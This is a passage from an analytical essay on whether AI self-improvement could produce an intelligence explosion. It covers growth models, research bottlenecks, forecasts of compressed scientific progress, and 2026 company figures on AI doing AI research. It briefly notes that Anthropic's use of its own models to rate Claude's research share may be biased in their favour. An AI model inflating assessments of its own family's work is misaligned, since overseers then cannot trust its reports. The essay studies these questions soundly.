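If r is 2, the tenth doubling takes 16 days and the twentieth takes 12 hours. Eth and Davidson recognised that training each new AI system could take months, but pointed out that better algorithms have historically made training more efficient, so AI systems might keep shortening the training time. But when efficiency doubles, a laboratory has to choose between training a better model in the same time and training an equally good one in half the time, or accept a smaller gain in both.

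Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) examines what happens when this delay can't fall to zero. Most models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Ord compares real self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. In AI development, the steps may last months or years.

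Suppose a system starts at level 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level. If the gains fed back continuously, the system would reach infinity after one year. If each generation takes a year instead, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. After ten years the level has more than 200 digits, but it is still finite, as it will be in every later year.

Ord proved that a system improving in steps reaches infinity only if its generation times have a finite total and its improvements have an infinite one. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on never add up to more than two years, but the total of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. The size of the improvements matters little. A system that gains the same amount each time will reach infinity if its generation times shrink fast enough. Even explosively growing gains can't make up for generation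 times that don't.

In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described a loop that meets both conditions. AI systems design faster computers and then run on them, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the speed reaches infinity after four years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation time can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software around it in seconds, but finding a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. He expects the improvements from these loops to run out soon unless the slower ones advance too.

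In the r = 2 example, suppose that each doubling takes one generation and that no generation can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 12, 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months as before, and all later doublings take three months each. Growth is then exponential, at sixteenfold a year, and never reaches infinity. But a thousandfold gain still takes only about 49 months, nine more than without the minimum. So although Ord's result is a strong objection to a literal singularity, it is only a weak objection to very fast change.

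If each three-month generation brought a bigger proportional gain than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential but still never reach infinity. The usual equation, dA/dt = kA^p, has no room for this. It gives exponential growth when the power p is exactly 1 and a finite-time singularity whenever p is greater than 1 (the r = 2 example corresponds to p = 1.5). Ord fills the gap with equations such as

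dA/dt = A log A.

This gives doubly exponential growth, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million at regular intervals. Such growth might occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each benefited slightly from the others' discoveries. Kurzweil preferred the same equation in 2003 because it avoids infinity. This kind of growth is rare in continuous models, but Ord argues that it becomes the default once generation time has a minimum.

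Ord considers it plausible that a real explosion would pass through several phases. Growth would start at its present exponential rate and speed up as AI systems took over the research. It would settle into a faster exponential once generation time could fall no further, then level off at some limit on algorithms, hardware, training data or intelligence. He doesn't model how much research each improvement takes or how many chips it needs, so he can't say how long each phase would last.

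We couldn't tell from a period of rising growth rates whether the curve was heading for infinity. If some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern could continue for ever and the measure would still be finite on any given date. The choice of measure can also mislead, because a system's average time between mistakes would become infinite if it simply stopped making mistakes on the tasks in the test.

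### A condition for acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when AI progress would speed up by itself, leaving aside whether it could become infinite. The lead author works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The paper defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips.

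The qualification matters because progress can also speed up when outside inputs grow. If r is 0.7, each doubling of software takes 35% more computing time than the last, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips slows down. But the world's stock of AI chips has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the laboratory's stock grew as fast, its first three doublings would take 7.9, 5.5 and 4.5 months. An outsider might mistake this speed-up for an intelligence explosion, even though the self-improvement loop is too weak to sustain one.

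Peter Sunehag of Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026). Sunehag calls improvement recursive only if each system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and if the gains continue from one system to the next. Progress may still accelerate in calendar time while every improvement takes more work, because more contributors join in or share their results better. The answer can also depend on whether human or machine work is counted, since an improvement may need more computation but fewer hours of people's time.

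The condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the speed of further improvement in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, an effect with elasticity a. They also make AI systems more capable, with elasticity b, and more capable systems find improvements faster, with elasticity c. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

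a + bc > 1.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the current level. If the level rises by 1% and the yearly improvement rises by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up.

Suppose a is 0.4, so better algorithms alone don't speed up discovery enough to keep growth steady. If b is 2 and c is 0.2, the total, a + bc, is 0.8, and growth slows unless outside inputs increase. If the AI systems then become more useful for research and c rises to 0.35, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, so any acceleration would have to come mainly from AI systems doing research.

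The same condition can also take the form of a product:

r × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

In Eth and Davidson's example, doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues include both people and computing power for experiments in their measure of research effort. They estimate that r is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year.

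An index from the research organisation Epoch AI measures AI capability by combining many tests into one score. Making algorithms 15% more efficient raises the score by about one point. When r is 1, progress is self-sustaining if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, because that is enough to produce the next point. A rough estimate of this productivity gain for recent models is 9% per point, which is below the threshold but probably rising.

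The threshold depends heavily on r, and if r is 1.7 or more, the same 9% would be enough. Across Davidson and Houlden's range for r, the threshold runs from about 4% to 38%. Researchers know least about how capability affects research effort. The equations also leave out generation time, so they can show that growth is speeding up at a given moment but not how far the acceleration could go before Ord's minimum limits it.

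### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers have to test ideas by training models. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model, according to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a laboratory with a fixed number of chips replaced its research staff with a hundred times as many AI systems, those systems might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. They would also need chips to run on, leaving fewer for experiments.

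How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. A hundred careful researchers might choose experiments so well that they needed far fewer, or they might all need to run the same large ones. A standard economic formula for total research effort is

R = (L^s/2 + E^s/2)^(1/s),

where L is research labour, E is computing power for experiments, and a lower s means that labour is a poorer replacement for computing power. Both inputs start at 1 and count equally. The table shows what happens when labour rises a hundredfold and computing power stays the same.

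| How well labour replaces computing power | Research effort after a hundredfold rise in labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (very negative s) | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly (s = −1) | 2 | 2 |
| Moderately (s near 0) | 10 | None |
| Well (s = 0.5) | 30 | None |

A hundred times as many researchers could therefore make research thirty times as fast or hardly change it. Economists have tried to work out which row is right from how laboratories responded when the relative price of staff and chips changed, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying how much labour and computing power teams get, which would be expensive. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice both.

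Eth and Davidson accept that fixed chips would slow progress but doubt they would stop it. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. This could keep progress going if small experiments are informative enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version, better algorithms are useless without a correspondingly large training run, so researchers with fixed chips would soon find only improvements they couldn't use.

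But people may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips every year. A laboratory that knew its supply of chips was fixed would look for algorithms that worked well in small runs, as university researchers already do. The history of AI research therefore can't show how badly a shortage of computing power would limit research designed to cope with it.

Other bottlenecks could appear inside the software itself. Suppose training has two stages that use equal computing power, and AI systems can improve only one. Even if they reduced the computing power that stage needs to zero, the whole process would become only twice as efficient. Progress would be fast for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Human judgement about which problems to work on, sometimes called research taste, could have the same effect if AI systems took over everything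 else. A shortage of good training data might too, although AI systems could perhaps produce more of it.

AI systems might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. Algorithms suit automated research because a computer can quickly test whether a new one works, while few such tests exist for a legal strategy or a history book. Self-improvement could then accelerate with little effect on most of the economy, and the correlation that Chalmers's restated argument depends on would fail.

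### Why full automation doesn't settle the matter

An intelligence explosion may not begin once AI systems can do all of AI research, although people often assume it will. Cunningham and colleagues treat the full automation of AI research as a separate milestone. AI systems reach it when they can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, even if laboratories still employ people because of regulation or habit. Progress could still slow down after that, as in the r = 0.7 row of the earlier table, where AI systems do all the research and each doubling takes longer than the last.

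Such a slowdown could start from a very high speed. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after full automation, laboratories could run many times more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. If this cut the first doubling from twelve months to one, a thousandfold gain would take about four and a half years instead of 53, even with r at 0.7 and each doubling slower than the last. A low r is therefore reassuring only if the initial jump in speed is small, and the bottleneck in experiments also affects the size of that jump.

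Full automation isn't necessary for acceleration. AI systems that still need human help could satisfy the condition if each improvement made them enough more useful. If the improvements fell short, revenue might make up the difference, since more capable AI earns money that pays for more chips and data, which lead to more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can make a software loop self-sustaining when it would otherwise fade. The economic loop would be slower, because people have to sell the products, build the data centres and connect them to electricity.

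A model that holds hardware fixed leaves out a large part of current progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together, these make the effective computing power behind AI grow about elevenfold a year, which the paper rounds down to ten. If the stock of chips stopped growing, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain. AI researchers would then have to make algorithmic progress about 2.2 times as fast as now to replace the lost growth in hardware.

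## 2024 to 2026: a century of invention in a decade

An intelligence explosion in software would at first improve only software. Medicines, aircraft and power stations would improve faster only if AI systems could also speed up research that has to wait for cells to grow, factories to open and officials to decide.

### Amodei's compressed century

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, estimated in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He imagined AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and direct experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants.

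Amodei didn't expect such systems to transform the world in days. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and intelligence likewise achieves little when something else is scarce. He listed five limits:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow no faster for a cleverer experimenter.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
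- Complexity. Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead.
- People. Laws, habits and governments hold back some inventions that work, such as nuclear power.
- Physical law. Nothing travels faster than light.

He expected intelligence to find ways round many of these limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells in a dish.

He bases his case for a tenfold speed-up on the claim that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. He says they had known about it since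 the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used this way.

The history of CRISPR supports Amodei's argument less than it seems to. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA in 1987, but nobody connected it with immunity until about 2005, when several groups matched the stretches between the repeats to viral DNA. By then, other researchers had sequenced enough viruses to make the comparison possible. The editing tool followed in 2012. A cleverer biologist might have saved some of the seven years after 2005, but in 1990 she would have been held back by a lack of data, the second limit on Amodei's list.

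Amodei was very sceptical that AI could make 100 years of progress in a single year, yet he was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which requires an average of at least 100 years of progress per year. He reasoned that each experiment takes a fixed amount of time, but many can run at once. A thousand drug trials can run in parallel, for example, but the first results still take about a year.

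He also argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs rises roughly with the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works half as well needs four times as many. The first COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators cleared them within nine months. Amodei hoped that AI would double the human lifespan to 150 years, but no trial can confirm that within a decade. He acknowledged that researchers would need to measure a reliable early sign of ageing instead.

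### From 25-fold growth to a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extended the claim from biology to technology in general. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to do the same thinking. Each year, running an AI model of a given ability takes about a tenth as much computing power as it did the year before, and the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. The effective number of AI researchers therefore grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

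MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI research effort is growing 600 times as fast as human research effort, because a 25-fold annual rise is a gain of 2,400%, and human effort grows 4% a year. That ratio depends on measuring growth over a whole year. AI effort doubles every 11 weeks and human effort every 18 years, so by doubling time AI effort grows about 80 times as fast. The difference hardly affects their argument. If AI systems did as much research as 100,000 people, at this rate they would match the world's ten million human researchers 17 months later, and eight billion researchers about two years after that.

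The tenfold fall in cost is the weakest part of the estimate. It rests mainly on the price of matching one model, GPT-3.5, on a test of general knowledge. That price fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens (fragments of words) in less than three years. But firms had strong reasons to make small models that did well on such tests, and the cost of original research may not fall as quickly. The trend also matters only once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this would likely happen within two decades and could happen within a few years.

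More research effort doesn't produce progress in proportion, and they allow for this with a standard economic model:

growth rate of technology = αS^0.75 / A^2.4,

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The power 0.75 is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's results, so doubling their number makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Dividing by A^2.4 allows for ideas getting harder to find. Both numbers come from the work of Bloom and colleagues on the whole economy, where returns to research are much lower than in computer chips.

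If research effort, S, keeps growing by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year, so a century of progress at today's rate is a 3.5-fold rise in productivity. Fitting that into a decade requires progress to be ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Multiplying 21.5 by 29 gives about 620, and they conclude that research effort must rise at least 600-fold.

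Their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. In it, the largest training runs stop growing, AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, and other trends slow by about 30%. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress. (They later give the low estimate as ten-billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table, but the argument doesn't need the larger number.)

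### What a 200-fold pace would take

Ten years at ten times today's pace would produce 100 years of progress at today's rate. Fitting 2,000 years of progress into a decade would require an average pace 200 times today's. The table uses the same equation to show how much research effort each pace needs, assuming effort grows at a steady rate throughout the decade. The results are somewhat more conservative than MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

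| Years of progress in a decade | Average pace | Yearly growth in research effort | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Today's | 4% | 1.5-fold |
| 100 | 10 times | 2.2-fold | 2,700-fold |
| 280 | 28 times | 5-fold | 10^7-fold |
| 660 | 66 times | 25-fold | 10^14-fold |
| 2,000 | 200 times | 6,000-fold | 10^38-fold |

Even in the paper's aggressive scenario, where AI research effort grows 25-fold every year for ten years, the equation gives only a third of 2,000 years of invention. The paper's evidence therefore supports a pace about ten times today's, and perhaps several times more. Nobody has offered comparable evidence for a 200-fold pace. Amodei's remark about 1,000 years of invention in 5 to 10 years would require 100 to 200 times today's pace, and he himself called the idea "perhaps absurd-sounding".

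Another change as large as the one since Roman times would require much less than a 200-fold speedup in invention. If change is measured by economic output, a tenfold speedup would produce one that large within 20 years.

AI researchers were split on whether progress could speed up this much. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them about the argument that AI systems doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was that the argument had a 41 to 60% chance of being broadly correct. The median had hardly changed since 2016, although AI had improved enormously, so the respondents were probably judging the argument's plausibility more than any new evidence.

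### 1925 to 2025 in ten years

To show what a tenfold pace would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade.

| Event | In history | In the compressed century |
|---|---|---|
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | 1931 | Late 1925 |
| Discovery of nuclear fission | 1938 | Mid-1926 |
| Second World War | Six years | About seven months |
| Start of the Manhattan Project | 1942 | October 1926 |
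| Atomic bomb on Hiroshima | Three years later | Three months later |
| Cuban missile crisis | 13 days in 1962 | 31 hours in late 1928 |
| First people on the Moon | 1969 | Mid-1929 |

In the compressed missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. The president's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that having to decide within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier choice.

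If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course and only the dates would change. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore add a second version, in which technology changes as much as it did between 1925 and 2025 but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of the time to understand each invention before the next arrived.

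The second version is the better guide, and it doesn't imply a 31-hour missile crisis. Faster invention would shorten a crisis only where technology sets the deadline, because it wouldn't by itself make governments negotiate faster. Technology partly set the deadline in 1962, when the Americans wanted to act before the Soviet missiles in Cuba were ready to fire. If engineers had readied the missiles in a tenth of the time, Kennedy would have had very little time to think.

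Outside a crisis, the main danger is that rules come too late. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. If talks took that long while technology moved at ten times today's pace, the treaty would come after the equivalent of 230 years of progress. Even short delays would matter. American regulators met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine nearly a month after the trial results, perhaps partly because the law requires 15 days' public notice of such meetings. At ten times today's pace, a delay of that length would span nearly ten months' worth of progress.

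### Experiments, factories and permits

The 600-fold estimate counts only the thinking involved in research. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that research also needs equipment and physical work, so they test what happens if neither grows. They assume total research effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is everything physical. A tenfold pace then needs an initial jump in thinking 3.7 times as large as before, followed by growth about 43% faster. Their projections are high enough to allow both.

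But this formula assumes that enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. If thinking is a poor replacement for equipment (s = −1 in the formula for chips and AI researchers, with the same 70:30 weights), even unlimited thinking makes research effort only 3.3 times as large and progress about 2.5 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse give little evidence on which assumption is more accurate.

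They also consider what happens if most useful work soon has to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. The pace of progress then rises by the same amount each time research effort doubles. A ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case for a tenfold speed-up "no longer seems clear". The case is weaker than they say, because progress reaches that pace only at the end of the decade. The average over the decade is about seven times today's pace, which gives about 70 years of progress, or less if ideas also get harder to find.

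They have three replies. One is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could make up for fields that have to wait. That is true, but it may not help people much. If half of all research ran 19 times as fast and the other half stayed at today's pace, the average speedup would be tenfold. A patient whose disease fell in the slow half would still get only ten years of medical progress in a decade.

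They also point out that AI systems could train for the equivalent of a million years on a single branch of mathematics and master many sciences at once. That would improve their reasoning, but experiments would still take just as long.

Their strongest reply is that abundant thinking would produce better experiments and new methods that avoid the slow steps, as Amodei also argued. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, avoided one such step by predicting the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, work that might have taken laboratories millions of researcher-years. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had determined through decades of slow work since the 1950s, and many fields have no comparable store of data. Finding a protein's shape is also only an early step towards a drug, and the trials that follow take as long as before.

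Factories are another bottleneck, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to ease by building more factories and more robots. Building a high-tech factory takes one to three years, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in ten months. If an automated factory can copy itself in two years, and three-quarters of factories are doing so at any time, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. That would be very fast growth for an industrial economy, but it comes to only four doublings in a decade, a sixteenfold increase. A laboratory that had to wait for new plants would be limited by construction time long before it ran out of ideas.

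Permits could cause further delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that a country that waived them would grow so fast that it would soon have most of the world's industry. This is plausible for robot factories but less so for medicines, because drug companies want to sell in rich countries, which will probably keep asking for their own evidence that a drug is safe.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing a method from making useful products, and both from the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they summarise their view as a "long causal chain" between what AI can do and its effect on society. AI does good or harm only when someone uses it, so laws, firms and institutions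 can shape the result at many points. They think this would still be true if AI began to improve itself.

Some expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, according to the magazine Prospect. AI systems that hospitals tried for predicting sepsis often failed with real patients. Self-driving cars took far longer than their makers expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. An older example is the electric motor, which was on sale in the 1880s but brought most factory owners little benefit until the 1920s, when they stopped driving every machine from one central shaft and rearranged the floor around small separate motors.

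In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cited a 2024 American survey in which about 40% of adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If each of those hours became 25% more productive, output per hour in the whole economy would rise by only 0.1 to 0.9%. AI systems have improved a great deal since the survey, so its figures are better evidence that use lags behind what the systems can do than of how much people use AI now.

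*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that effects can arrive gradually even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. That is correct, since a hyperbola also rises gradually at first. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can hold even if AI differs from the electric motor in some respects, because it requires only that people, who change their habits slowly, still decide whether to use what machines invent.

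Much of this is compatible with a century of invention in a decade, because laboratories might discover far more than society could absorb, as Finney suggested in 1998. The two sides disagree most sharply about inventions that do harm without wide adoption. A single group can use a new pathogen, whereas a new medicine helps few people until thousands of doctors prescribe it. The United States built and used an atomic bomb within about three years, without households or firms having to change their ways. The dangers MacAskill and Moorhouse list include engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and armies of robots that obey one leader. Slow adoption would protect people less from these dangers than from economic upheaval.

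Faster invention might make delays in adoption more dangerous. If a hospital needs ten years to adopt a new vaccine technology and an attacker needs one year to adopt a new weapon, faster invention helps the attacker first.

### Change that feels gradual

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought that people might live through very fast change without finding it strange. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the take-off had already started and that AI might one day do a decade's research in a year or even a month. But he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", so that someone amazed that AI can write a paragraph soon wonders when it will write a novel. He described progress as a smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

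Altman's description fits steady exponential growth. It fits a tenfold rise in the pace of change less well, because people could then remember when change was slower. How fast change feels is also a poor measure of how fast it is. A commuter who passes a building site every day notices little change from one day to the next, even if a tower goes up within a year.

Altman's point weakens the claim that people could not imagine life after a singularity. The Roman finds the present bewildering because he skips two thousand years. People who live through a change meet it one step at a time and can learn to use each invention before the next arrives. But learning takes human time, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say will not speed up. At ten times the pace, someone who now has a year to get used to a new technology would have about five weeks.

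Gradual change also makes it hard to agree that anything unusual is happening, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest choosing a trigger in advance, such as the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Governments could prepare measures that start at that point, although they would first have to agree on how to measure the share of work automated.

### Mathematics and an enzyme

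Amodei predicted that AI would speed up some fields much more than others, as did MacAskill and Moorhouse. Mathematics should advance early because it needs no laboratory, while biology should lag. Two announcements in autumn 2026 allow a first test of this prediction.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. According to The Next Web, they include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one class of shapes. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI said results without such proofs could contain errors.

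A Lean proof is very strong evidence that a theorem is true. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript, and no program can judge whether the theorem is important. OpenAI released the manuscripts only on 6 October, so other mathematicians have had hardly any time to do either.

The release is hard to convert into years of progress. Mathematicians publish something like 100,000 papers a year, so 722 manuscripts equal less than three days of the field's output. But their importance could be much greater, because one correct proof of a long-standing conjecture can matter more than thousands of ordinary papers.

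Two weeks earlier, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its AI system Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in the New York Times, then reported that a group in Copenhagen disputed the credit. The group says it had already studied the enzyme system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed an idea or an interpretation, but it started from knowledge that people had spent years gathering.

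The contrast fits the prediction but supports it only weakly, because it compares two announcements that companies chose to make about their own products. Mathematics may also appear to be ahead partly because its results are easier to confirm, since a computer can check whether a proof is valid but no similar test can show how to divide the credit for an enzyme. Being able to check results quickly is still useful, because it lets a field build on them sooner.

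### Preparing for inventions on no list

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for preparation, but they admit that their list of dangers leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, "which might be most of them". New concepts are even harder to foresee. In their view, even someone who tried hard in 1925 could not have come close to predicting many of the next century's challenges.

They recommend measures that would improve decisions whatever problems arise. Civil servants who handle secret material often can't use the best AI systems, so governments could change their rules and start training staff now. Developers could build tools that check claims and make forecasts, and test them before a crisis. These measures would cost little and be useful even without an intelligence explosion, but they would also help people with bad aims make better decisions.

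A more specific method, which governments have used before, is to write rules about kinds of harm instead of particular devices. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of poisonous gases, similar materials and bacteriological weapons. The ban already covered the first nerve agent when a German chemist discovered it in 1936. It also covered engineered germs, decades before anyone knew the structure of DNA. But the protocol did not stop Italy, which had ratified it, from using mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935, and it did not cover atomic bombs.

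People can also watch for harm without knowing what will cause it. In 1981 a technician at the US Centers for Disease Control noticed unusual orders for a drug used to treat a rare form of pneumonia, and doctors described the first cases of AIDS that June. Researchers did not identify the virus, HIV, until two years later. The warning came late, because HIV had already been spreading among people for decades. A fast-moving threat would require much more sensitive monitoring.

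MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree now, while neither knows which of them will build superintelligence first, to respect each other's sovereignty and share the gains. Each country might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them. Once one was clearly ahead, it would have much less reason to sign. The agreement would cover the gains from any invention, including those nobody has thought of yet, but each side would need a way to enforce it.

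They also discuss slowing the explosion itself, for example by requiring tests before companies release new systems. A country with a large lead could pause when something unexpected appeared without falling behind. They also suggest that speeding up AI software now might help, because it would leave fewer easy improvements for AI systems to find later and so spread the change over more years. This would help only if people used the extra years to prepare. It would also bring the first surprises sooner, when the institutions meant to deal with them are least ready.

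## 2024 to 2026: is AI speeding up AI research?

The trigger that MacAskill and Moorhouse proposed would require measuring how much of AI research is already done by AI systems. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures of roughly this kind about themselves, and in November an outside group published a detailed check of Anthropic's figures.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers accepted into the company's software in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025.

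In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic offered a more direct measure of research. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which may be biased in favor of models from the same family. If the bias was the same in both months, the rise is still evidence of a real increase, though the 26% figure may be too high.

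Benjamin Todd, quoted in the thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the trend and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. That is a long way to extend six months of data. Claude's share of the research also can't keep growing at its early pace as it nears 100%, and the last tasks are probably the hardest to automate.

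In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed still needed human help. So the intern can't be relied on to work alone for a full day, though OpenAI's definition doesn't require that. OpenAI made the measurements itself.

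Amodei wrote the same month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is clearly true in Ord's broad sense of the term, but because that sense is so broad, the claim tells us little about speed. Anthropic was more specific in its June post, writing that Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but was much weaker at choosing goals.

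### Why more code isn't the same as faster research

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, and planning, reading and waiting for experiments take the rest. If Claude wrote all the code instantly, the project would take 60% as long, so research would go 1.67 times as fast. Code per day would rise by the same factor, because each project would still need the same amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that engineers are also producing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, or using more lines to do the same things. Extra tests and one-off tools are useful, but probably worth less per line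 than the code people used to write by hand.

Thomas Kwa of METR argued that the gain was still large. Kwa (2026) assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before, and tried several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. For example, suppose output is C^0.4 × W^0.6, where C is code and W is all other work. Eight times as much code and the same amount of other work would multiply output by 8^0.4, or about 2.3. If the new code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.7.

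So the answer depends on the quality of the code, which a count of lines can't measure. Kwa said that others at METR disagreed with him, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person besides him had.

### What employees say

Another way to measure the effect is to ask researchers, but they can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI tools. Tasks took them 19% longer with the tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. AI systems have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still be bad at judging their own speed.

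Anthropic nevertheless relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence. It had too few respondents and too few answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because other tests had shown that the model could not do such research.

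In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, raised similar doubts about a survey on the model Mythos. It asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that by October, employees in informal polls were saying Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

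Even a real twelvefold gain for each employee wouldn't make the company twelve times as fast if they all had to wait for the same chips.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

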